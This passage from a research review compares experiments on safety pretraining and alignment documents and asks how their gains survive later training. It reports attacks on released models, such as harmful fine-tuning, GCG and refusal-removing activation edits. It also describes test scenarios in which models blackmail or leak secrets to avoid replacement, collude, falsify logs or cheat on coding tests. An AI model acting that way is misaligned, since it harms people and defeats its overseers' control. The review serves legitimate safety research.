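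The control model, which never received the measures, is also unusual because it was trained only on safe pages. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, training only on safe pages raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. A developer who skipped the measures would usually train on ordinary web text, so comparing an intervention model with this control probably overstates the benefit of the measures by a few points.

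Korbak and colleagues got their best results when the intervention began at the start of pretraining. Part of the reason may be that their models with later interventions had first trained on ordinary text, including toxic sentences, and then had to stop imitating it, while those of Sam and colleagues had first trained only on safe pages. How text is generated may also matter. Starting generation from a "good" marker resembles SafeBeam more than ordinary sampling, because both rely on a link between a special token and a kind of text, and a model has more time to learn that link if training on it begins early.

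Differences between neighbouring starting points may also be noise, because the bands on the plots show variation between five rounds of sampling answers, not between repeated pretraining runs. Pretraining one model took six to seven days on 32 H100 chips. The measures did not make the models noticeably less helpful. On harmless requests, an early start slightly reduced refusals under ordinary sampling. It slightly increased them under SafeBeam, but the answers the model gave were more helpful.

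### A cleaner corpus and a more toxic assistant

An experiment with a different model and corpus supports the finding that pretraining on safe pages alone gives poor results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a web corpus with most toxic text filtered out, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the share of 4chan from 0% to 25%, so the corpus grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Unlike most teams, they trained each version twice with different seeds.

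They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These were a prompt that asked for respectful text, steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes, and SFT and DPO with public datasets. An automatic scorer rated the models' continuations from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts. Toxigen's prompts concern minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts has unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic endings.

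| Later treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

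The base model trained on the cleaner corpus was less toxic than the one trained with 4chan data, but it was the more toxic of the two after every later treatment. If the clean corpus counts as the safety measure, its advantage on Toxigen went from 8.1 points before post-training to −11.4 points after DPO, a retention of −1.4. Retention on Real Toxicity Prompts was −1.1. DPO lowered the clean model's Toxigen score by only 2.5 points, compared with 22 points for the model trained with 4chan data. Li and colleagues argue that training on more toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it with less effect on everything else.

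The result is much weaker for SFT, where the models differed by less than 2 points on Toxigen and a little over 2 on the other test. Steering gave the largest differences, but the strongest setting also raised the loss on ordinary web text, from 2.62 to 3.23 for the model trained with 4chan data and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean one. The score of 2.6 therefore comes from a model that had become considerably worse at predicting language. Weak steering avoided most of that increase and still more than halved the toxicity on Toxigen relative to the clean model. DPO is the more convincing comparison because the losses after it were almost equal, at 2.73 and 2.71.

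Adding more toxic text helped only up to a point. After DPO, the Toxigen score was 33.9 with 5% of 4chan, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. A share that works for a corpus of about 20 billion tokens may be far too high for one of several trillion, where even a small fraction contains plenty of examples. The models with 4chan were also trained on more text in total, because the team didn't add an equal amount of clean text to the control. At 10% the difference is only about 2 billion tokens, which seems unlikely to explain a reversal of this size.

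A model that has learned from 4chan might also become abusive again if someone trained it further. An experiment by Maini and colleagues is slightly reassuring. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, their model trained on ordinary web text complied with fewer harmful requests than the one trained only on safe pages, so exposure to harmful text didn't make the later damage worse. But they measured compliance, not toxicity, and ordinary web text is much milder than 4chan. Li and colleagues tested their models against GCG. Under strong steering, GCG succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the model whose training data included 4chan, a difference that could be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time with both.

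These results don't mean that developers should add abusive text to a corpus, because the rewritten pages in Maini and colleagues' recipe also cover harmful subjects without giving the model the original wording to imitate. No experiment has yet compared rewriting with exposure to 4chan-style text under the same preference training. Such a comparison would show whether a model needs to train on toxic language itself or only on a description of what is wrong with it.

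### Attacks on the released models

Maini and colleagues published their models, and two other teams attacked those models. The attacks tested forms of tampering that fine-tuning on GSM8K cannot simulate. However, the results are not independent evidence about the pretraining recipe, because any quirk in the original training runs would affect every study that uses these models.

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of the instruction-tuned models, one with ordinary pretraining and one pretrained on data screened by the harm filter. They trained both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers for five passes (1,218 steps), using full-parameter training and LoRA. They then graded answers to 250 new requests on whether the model tried to comply and how useful its answer would be.

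The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt. The same team's biology filter still had a visible effect at the end of an attack that used about eight times as many sequences. Circuit breaking worked well here, although it had failed quickly in the biology experiment. Training the models on compliant but incompetent answers, in the hope that an attacker would get useless instructions, was largely ineffective.

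The filter also made one attack easier. When the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the filtered model was considerably more likely than the unfiltered one to follow those examples. This attack doesn't require training the model, special hardware or access to the weights. But both models resisted a GCG attack and manipulation of their activations fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues say these results support their view that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensity, and they warn that results from models of this size may not hold for larger ones.

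Their experiment leaves out the rewritten pages, refusals, essays and tags, so it tests the version that had already done worst after training on GSM8K. The full recipe might withstand the same 1,218 steps better. Its low attack success rate after GSM8K doesn't show whether it would, because training on mathematics problems, unlike training on thousands of compliant answers, doesn't teach a model to comply.

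In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested more of the safety pretraining recipe by editing the models' activations to suppress refusals, which requires no fine-tuning. The model trained with the full set of measures lost the fewest refusals. Adding either tags or refusals to the rewritten text also reduced the loss. The models trained on ordinary text, safe pages alone or rewritten text alone all lost refusals, although the rewritten-text model had refused the most harmful prompts before the edit. A developer who compared the models only before the edit would therefore have chosen one whose refusals were easy to remove.

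The test used only 50 harmful prompts, so each model's refusal rate has a standard error of up to 7 points. It also counted refusals without checking whether the other answers were useful. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the Safety Pretraining models they tested was trained on refusals without also being trained on rewritten text. Qwen3, an open model outside the Safety Pretraining family, lost no refusals after the edit. Resisting this edit therefore doesn't require safety measures in pretraining, unless the edit missed whatever controls refusal in Qwen3.

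## Experiments with documents about AI behaviour, then instruction and preference training

Some researchers add documents in which AI systems behave well, rather than removing or rewriting harmful text. These documents can make a base model far less likely to choose a harmful action, but results differ on how much of this gain survives ordinary post-training. Most of it survived training on more than two million conversations in one experiment, but it disappeared after 5,000 short instruction examples in another.

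### Four models and 4,174 questions

Tice and colleagues based their test questions on writing about AI risk, including company blogs, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters. They had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, use these texts to write scenarios in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. The misaligned action is tempting because it would help an AI with almost any goal, for example by preventing its shutdown or getting it more resources. Of the 4,174 questions, 1,503 are held out, with no matching training documents.

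The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The control model trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, the team used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The filter removed any document that contained a name such as HAL 9000 or OpenAI, or that mentioned a robot alongside a word such as "kills" or "deceives". The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one model's documents, AIs chose the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned one. The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative.

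The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents. The last two columns differ only in the system prompt.

| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (control) | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
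| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

In the base models, adding documents that showed good conduct worked much better than filtering out discussion of bad conduct. Doing both lowered the rate to 4.2%. After post-training, however, doing both was only about 2 percentage points better than adding the documents alone, so a developer could skip the filtering and lose little.

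The kind of document also mattered. Tice and colleagues added fiction during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both kinds of story did much worse than the documents based on test scenarios. Many of the tokens in the stories describe plot and scenery, and the heroes rarely face the high-stakes choices in the test. It is unclear how much of the main result depends on documents that closely resemble the test questions.

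### How much of the gap remained

All four models went through the same post-training, based on the Olmo 3 recipe but without its reinforcement learning. They made two passes over 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, and then trained with DPO on preference pairs, about a tenth of which concerned safety. The paper's main text gives 270,000 pairs, but its list of datasets adds up to 259,922.

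The paper's main comparison, 34% for the control model against 9% for the model with aligned documents, uses the prompt specifying a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The base models' prompts described them only as an AI, so the closest match after post-training is the prompt "You are an AI assistant".

The two base models differed by 35.5 percentage points on the questions with matching documents and by 33.7 points on the held-out ones. The retention figures below are each later gap divided by the corresponding base-model gap.

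| System prompt after post-training | Later gap, matching documents | Retention | Later gap, held-out questions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering instructions only | 21.7 points | 61% | 19.6 points | 58% |
| AI assistant | 28.6 points | 81% | 29.2 points | 87% |
| Helpful AI assistant | 26.2 points | 74% | 26.5 points | 79% |
| Helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant | 24.2 points | 68% | 24.2 points | 72% |

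With the closest prompt, about four-fifths of the gap remained (77% in log-odds). With only instructions on how to answer, about three-fifths remained on either scale. Results were similar on the held-out questions, so the surviving effect was not limited to scenarios from the training documents. The filter's effect was smaller, and a smaller share of it survived. Its 14-point gap fell to 10 points with the AI assistant prompt and to 4 points with the answering instructions alone.

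These results show that the aligned documents can have a lasting effect, but the post-training was a weak test of this. With the AI assistant prompt, post-training lowered the control model's rate by less than 4 points. The control model had little chance to catch up because the safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, not the deception and power-seeking measured in the evaluation.

Tice and colleagues gave the same questions to released models of similar size. With the AI assistant prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 13.0% of the time and OLMo 3 7B 13.6%. Neither had trained on the added documents, but both scored close to the 12.4% of the model that had. The two OLMo models had trained on far more text and were much more capable in general, averaging 64% and 66% on the capability tests against 49% for the control model. Llama 2 7B, an older and weaker model, chose the misaligned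 action 29.6% of the time. The documents might therefore add much less to a model with a larger training budget.

The control model's high rate of misaligned choices may also be partly due to its tendency to choose options by their position, which was the strongest of any model in the study. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would choose the misaligned one exactly 50% of the time.

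Effects less closely related to the documents' subject did not last as well. Before post-training, the model trained on aligned documents scored lower than the control for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on these traits.

### Two unexpected results

The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs was less safe than the control before post-training but safer afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiment, in which models trained on toxic text responded better to later training against toxicity. A document about a misbehaving AI also describes the better action the AI rejected, so the model may have learned to tell bad actions from better ones.

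That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect depended on when the model trained on the documents. When the team added documents about misaligned AIs only during midtraining or just after it, the finished models chose the misaligned action 47% and 48% of the time, worse than the control's 41%. These models had trained on about a tenth as many of the documents as the model that received them throughout, so the benefit may require more documents or earlier exposure. The model that received them throughout also began to improve before post-training. Its rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of documents about misaligned AIs had not changed. The researchers found no obvious fault in their setup that would explain this drop.

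Surprisingly, post-training also made the model trained on aligned documents slightly worse. Its rate rose from 9.2% to 12.4% with the AI assistant prompt, and from 5.9% to 9.6% on the held-out questions. The team attributes this to the same mismatch between the safety examples and the test. The mismatch explains why post-training didn't help, but it explains less fully why the rate rose. Another possibility is that any long training on other subjects weakens what a model learned from the documents.

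### Adding the documents late

Most developers would prefer to add alignment documents to a finished base model to avoid repeating pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested this approach by training two more models, each on about 500 million tokens of the aligned documents. For one model, they spread the documents through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the other, they added a billion tokens of training after midtraining, half of it from these documents.

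| When the model saw aligned documents | Document tokens | Base model | After post-training | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |

The post-trained results are for the AI assistant prompt. The model trained on the documents after midtraining lost more of its gain than the one trained on them throughout, but it finished only 2 points worse, used a tenth of the documents and didn't need a new pretraining run. A developer would probably accept the 2-point difference, so low retention is not always a reason to reject a method.

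Spreading the same number of late documents more thinly gave the worst finished model. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the comparison on filtered text, where the three rates after post-training were 10.6%, 17.5% and 14.5%. Each rate comes from a single training run, but the agreement between the two comparisons makes chance a less likely explanation. The documents added at the end held up better than those added in midtraining, so the results don't fit a simple rule that earlier documents have longer-lasting effects.

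### Further fine-tuning, harmless and harmful

A company that fine-tunes an assistant for its own work could accidentally undo the safety gain from pretraining. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates stayed close to what they were before this extra training.

The team presents this as evidence against alignment elasticity, the return to pretraining behaviour that Ji and colleagues had reported. For the model trained on aligned documents, however, a return would have meant becoming slightly safer, from about 12% back to 9%. The control model had little room to revert, since its rate had fallen only from 45% to 41%. The model trained on misaligned documents is a better test because post-training had lowered its rate from 51% to 27%, and it did not revert either.

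The test is milder than its length suggests because the multiple-choice questions in the new training data had already appeared in midtraining, and the Python conversations came from the same collection as the earlier instruction data.

A much smaller amount of harmful data had a very different effect. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it misbehave on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models with LoRA on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then had a judge model rate the models' answers to unrelated questions, and counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

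Every model became misaligned on all three datasets, and none did consistently better than the others. The aligned documents had changed the model's usual choices but did not protect them from further training. After training on financial advice, the model given those documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The models also chose more misaligned actions on the original two-option questions.

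*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests inoculation prompting as a possible remedy. This method adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the harmful fine-tuning examples, so that the model can learn to misbehave when asked without learning to do so by default. The researchers applied it to three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two with alignment pretraining and one without.

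Strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across all three models. The similar starting rates agree with the earlier finding that alignment pretraining alone gives no protection. Inoculation's effects with and without alignment pretraining were equal to within 3 percentage points. That margin is wide for an effect of about 7 points, but the near-zero final rates make substantial interference between the two methods unlikely. Some protection remained even when the test prompt included the instruction to misbehave, so the models had not simply learned to misbehave only when given that instruction.

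### A gain that disappeared

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh used roughly 3,000 documents to teach a model compassion for animals. They chose this value partly because ordinary safety training rarely covers it, which makes the effect of the documents easier to see. One document, a memo to an urban planning commission, claims that standard assistant training leads an AI to care about animals of its own accord.

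The experiment started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. One copy trained on the documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses not focused on animals. A higher score in the table means more compassionate answers.

| Later instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
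|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents' advantage fell to 17% of its original size after 2,500 examples and to about 1% after 5,000. The final difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract correctly reports that the advantage disappears, but its list of contributions includes the claim that the gains survive conventional fine-tuning.

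This experiment compares two ways of teaching compassion. The table has no untreated model, so equal scores don't mean that either model lost all its compassion. The model trained on documents did lose some, since its score fell by 29 points over the first 2,500 examples. Over the next 2,500, both scores rose, and the gap closed because the other model gained 10 points. The researchers suspect that this rise came from differences in structure between their questions and answers and the Alpaca data.

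The model trained on documents also learned from more text about compassion, 5.12 million tokens compared with 0.19 million, because only the short answers counted in the other model's training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the difference in scores can't be credited to the document format alone.

Their test has just 26 questions, on subjects such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species. Another language model checks each answer against up to 13 criteria, which include citing scientific evidence, discussing trade-offs and suggesting practical ways to reduce harm. The researchers ran the test 30 times, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 points. Repeating the questions makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other questions. The researchers had not yet compared the judge model's ratings with those of human experts.

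A long answer has more chances to meet such criteria than a short one. The compassionate answers in the training data averaged only 74 tokens, and the answers in Alpaca are also short. Both kinds of training may have taught the models to write less, which would lower their scores even if their values stayed the same. Comparing answers of equal length would show how much length affects the scores.

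Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared the model trained on animal documents with a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The animal-document model did better on 15 questions that included compassion towards humans, a subject its documents never mentioned. The difference was still significant after instruction tuning (p = 0.009). This suggests that some of the effect survived, although the test was even smaller and the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

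### Order or content

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from that of Tice's team because of the order of training. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice's team added theirs before any instruction tuning. Documents added to an assistant might change it only superficially, so more instruction data could easily restore its old behaviour.

Another of their own experiments provides evidence against this. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,400 documents and then gave it conventional instruction tuning, the same order that Tice and colleagues used, but compassion scores again fell sharply.

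The content of the documents is another possible explanation. In that experiment, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. Tice's documents make the same link to AI and also describe specific choices much like those in the test. Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) credit content in the title of a related paper, *Constitutional midtraining: Content presence drives alignment gains*. According to Baines and colleagues, that paper found gains in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist pressure or conflict after SFT.

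The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Tice's models saw at least 500 million tokens of documents, about 100 times as many as the model in the compassion experiment. Tice's training also adjusted every weight, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used LoRA. A direct test would train one model on the documents before instruction tuning and another on the same documents after it, then give both identical further training. Repeating the test with different documents would show whether content matters more than order.

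### Documents that change the effect of fine-tuning

In the experiments described so far, the later training had little to do with the documents. When developers choose fine-tuning data that supports the documents, the gap between the treated and control models can grow after pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports this for a method that teaches a model about its intended character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the treated model scored 52.1% on questions about its principles and the control scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning that linked the assistant to the character. A developer who tested only the base models might have abandoned a method that worked.

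*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how documents and fine-tuning can work together. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec's reason was that good things should be affordable, and the other's was a preference for American culture.

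For each spec, they trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about that spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers on politics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The results cover four training seeds, so they are unlikely to come from one lucky run.

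The team then tested a more serious case with two Qwen models. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The midtraining documents explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only ordinary single-turn conversations that followed the spec, with no email tasks.

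| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before either treatment | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents with fine-tuning worked far better than using either alone. Li and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same level of safety as it did without them.

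Part of the advantage disappeared with enough fine-tuning. When Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on many examples with written-out reasoning, its rate of harmful actions approached zero whether or not it had first trained on the documents. The researchers say this may be a floor effect, or it may mean that documents add little once a developer has plenty of good fine-tuning data. They call for harder tests.

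In these experiments, the fine-tuning data always agreed with the spec. Baines and colleagues examined what happens when a little of the data conflicts with it. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter favours qualified crews that have had the least work and contains nothing about cost.

The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew.

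In conversation, both versions could recall the charter, and their answers favoured its rules over profit about equally often. A developer who only asked the models about their values would have missed the change.

The documents also gave limited help with rules missing from the fine-tuning data. They covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the researchers left two out of the fine-tuning examples. The large model followed the missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control trained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the researchers also replaced the documents' worked examples of these clauses with general descriptions. Most results come from one training run per setting and from a single invented task, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

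An informal 2026 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote a description of desirable traits, trained the model on documents about a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated them. They tested it in situations unlike the training data. In one, it played a therapist while another model posed as a patient with delusions and tried to get it to confirm them. In others, it acted as an agent that was pressured to break rules or threatened with replacement.

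Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on every alignment test. The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the effect of the conversations. The team spent weeks on failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's general ability, before getting results with little change in it. They had more success when they started from a pretrained model, because adding documents to a finished assistant could make it forget how to chat or use tools. This is a practical reason to train on the documents first, whether or not that order also makes their effects last longer.

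The early versions of the model could describe the desired traits but didn't show them reliably in conversation. Baines and colleagues saw a similar gap between their models' claims and behaviour. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor way to check whether a gain has survived.

### Comparing the experiments

The experiments differ widely in scale. The table lists the largest model for which each gives detailed results.

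| Experiment | Model size | Document tokens | Later training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 0.5 to 5.5 billion | 2.15 million conversations, then DPO | Two-option questions much like the documents |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | 5 million | 5,000 general examples | Open questions about new situations |
| Li and colleagues | 32 billion | 41 million | Up to 80,000 examples that agreed with the documents | An email agent using tools |
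| Baines and colleagues | about 110 billion | 190 million | General instruction data, then 8,192 task examples | The fine-tuning task, with the two motives in conflict |

The amount of later training doesn't predict which gains survive. Tice's gain survived more than 400 times as many examples as the compassion gain did, yet 164 examples were enough to reverse the effect of the charter documents. Those 164 examples directly contradicted the documents, while the conversations used in Tice's later training were mostly about other subjects. The content of the later data therefore seems to matter more than its quantity, although the compassion result shows that unrelated data can also weaken a gain.

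Using more documents may help, since the experiment with the most documents produced the most durable gain. But a high ratio of documents to fine-tuning data does not guarantee durability. The charter documents contained thousands of times as many tokens as the conflicting examples, which still overrode their effect. In the compassion experiment, the documents probably also contained more tokens than the 5,000 short examples that followed.

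The effect of model size is harder to judge because no two of these teams used the same documents and tests. In the charter experiment, the documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose the team tried, up to 50 million tokens, but they did affect the larger models. A small model may therefore show no gain to retain. Size alone did not make the larger models' gains last, since they were still easy to reverse.

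How closely the test resembles the documents also affects how to read the results. Tice's gain lasted on questions with the same format and similar dilemmas, but most of the personality differences disappeared. Li's team found large gains on a test that was much less like the documents, after fine-tuning that had reinforced the same principles. OpenAI later combined Tice's documents with reinforcement learning and more realistic tests, which is a harder test of whether a gain lasts than two-option questions can provide.

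## Experiments that add reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may score a model only on whether its programs work. Such a score neither rewards nor penalises honesty, so a long run might preserve a safety gain or change it in unintended ways. Few teams have measured the gains from documents about AI behaviour after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the gains survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. In another, which used mathematics and coding, the expected gain appeared reliably only on questions much like the documents.

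### OpenAI's three models

OpenAI tested whether the method of Tice and colleagues works for a model closer to a commercial product. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, that had completed ordinary pretraining, and made three versions of it. They trained the first on 230,000 documents, roughly 340 million tokens, about AIs that choose the aligned action, and the second on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned one. The third, the control, went straight to post-training. All the documents came from the collection Tice's team had published. In one, an AI that monitors another AI's code in a data centre is honest about what it finds. In another, a monitor notices a security flaw and does not report it.

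All three versions then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. Neither stage included safety training, which could have hidden or amplified an effect of the documents.

The finished versions did about equally well on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on competitive programming problems, so general ability is unlikely to explain differences in their behavior.

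### Results near the documents and far from them

| Tests | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Both compared with the control | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions from Tice's team | Aligned documents clearly better | Control in between | Flat or slightly down, except after misaligned documents, where scores rose and then fell |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, split on two | At least as good on all seven | Better on all but the blackmail test |
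| Tasks done with tools | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average | A larger effect than that of the documents |

On the two-option questions, the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three versions chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which have no matching documents. A floor effect may partly explain the small gaps, since the control had little misconduct left to reduce.

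The chat tests were more varied. One checked answers against OpenAI's model spec. Another used de-identified ChatGPT conversations, chosen because earlier models had tended to deceive the user at that point. The two document-trained versions differed on only two tests. The version trained on aligned documents did better in a scenario where a model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement, while the version trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both versions clearly beat the control on these two tests.

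The tasks with tools were either scenarios that tempt a model to break rules secretly or coding problems that have no honest solution. One problem requires a program faster than any program could be, so a model that passes its tests must have cheated. The version with aligned documents did best on tests for collusion between AI agents and for falsified logs, but worst on a task about checking long documents. Each version had only one training run, so these mixed results could easily be due to chance.

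### Fading or failing to generalise

OpenAI writes in its introduction that the effects of misaligned documents "tend to disappear" after reasoning post-training. The two-option results fit this claim poorly, since the versions still scored in the expected order at the end, and the scores of the control and the version with aligned documents had hardly changed.

The lack of a difference on the other tests has two possible explanations. The documents may have changed the model's behavior broadly, with post-training then erasing most of the change, or they may have changed only its answers to questions like those in the documents. Telling these apart requires scores on the same tests before and after post-training. The researchers tracked scores during reinforcement learning, but this came after SFT, so the scores can't show whether SFT had already closed a gap. Scores from before SFT would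 be hard to get, because a base model can't carry out a long task with tools.

On six of the seven chat tests, alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even though the rewards were for correct mathematics and code. The control could therefore catch up without the document-trained versions getting worse. The alignment of the version trained on misaligned documents rose and then fell, so the size of a gap can also depend on when the developer stops training. Testing that version only at its peak would have made the documents look less harmful than they did at the end.

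OpenAI offers several explanations for its results. The documents may have made AI conduct more salient to the model, helping it learn better conduct from fewer steps of reinforcement learning. The amount or type of text may have been wrong, and mixing the documents in during pretraining might have had a more lasting effect. The researchers chose midtraining because it is easier to try out.

They also raise the possibility that such documents teach a model to recognise tests. A model that has read thousands of stories about AIs facing temptation may notice when a test resembles them and behave well for that reason. This would explain why both document-trained versions matched or beat the control. It would also fit with the two largest advantages coming from invented situations rather than from the test built on real conversations. But several other tests with invented situations showed little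 advantage, so the pattern is weak evidence. Comparing the versions on ordinary conversations that contain no sign of a test would help check this explanation.

### Comparison with instruction and preference training

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens | About o4-mini's size, with the company's own pretraining |
| Aligned documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | 0.34 billion tokens after pretraining |
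| Later training | SFT on about 4 billion tokens, then DPO | SFT, then RLVR |
| Safety examples in later training | Yes | No |
| Written-out reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | Two-option questions, chat and tasks with tools |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that aligned documents helped after post-training on the two-option questions, the only main test they share, but they differ on how much. Tice's team didn't run the chat tests or the tasks with tools. Its most distant test was the personality questionnaire, on which most differences between the models also disappeared.

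Even the results for misaligned documents agree once we account for when the documents were added. In Tice's experiment, the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining ended up safer than the control, but the models trained on them late ended up less safe. OpenAI also added them late, and its models ranked in the same order on the same questions.

The gaps are most likely smaller because the starting model was stronger. Like the released OLMo models that Tice's team tested, it probably chose the aligned action most of the time without the documents, so the documents had little to improve.

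The number of document tokens explains less. Tice's models that were given the documents late were trained on only about 1.5 times as many document tokens as OpenAI's model, and they still kept more than half of their gain. However, OpenAI's model had probably been trained on much more ordinary text beforehand, so the documents may have been a smaller share of its training.

The absence of safety training doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's gaps were smaller. It should have made them larger, because the control had less chance to catch up, unless the documents work mainly by making safety training more effective.

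That leaves reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, whose effects the comparison cannot separate. Reasoning at length may lead a model to a good answer regardless of how it initially predicted an AI would act. Researchers could test this by asking OpenAI's finished models the same questions with and without reasoning. Neither team isolated the effect of the training method, which would require training one copy of a document-trained model and its control with DPO and another copy of both with RLVR, keeping everything else the same.

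### Reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of safety training at Anthropic, reports a more favourable result. The work began after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, in tests with fictional scenarios. The team wrote documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should think and behave, and added stories about AIs that act well. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

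With a large set of these documents, followed by SFT on general conversations, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The team then asked whether such gains last through reinforcement learning, using four versions of a model in the class of Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line. They differed in the training they received beforehand:

| Version | Documents about the constitution | SFT |
|---|---|---|
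| 1 | No | General conversations and tasks |
| 2 | Yes | The same data as version 1 |
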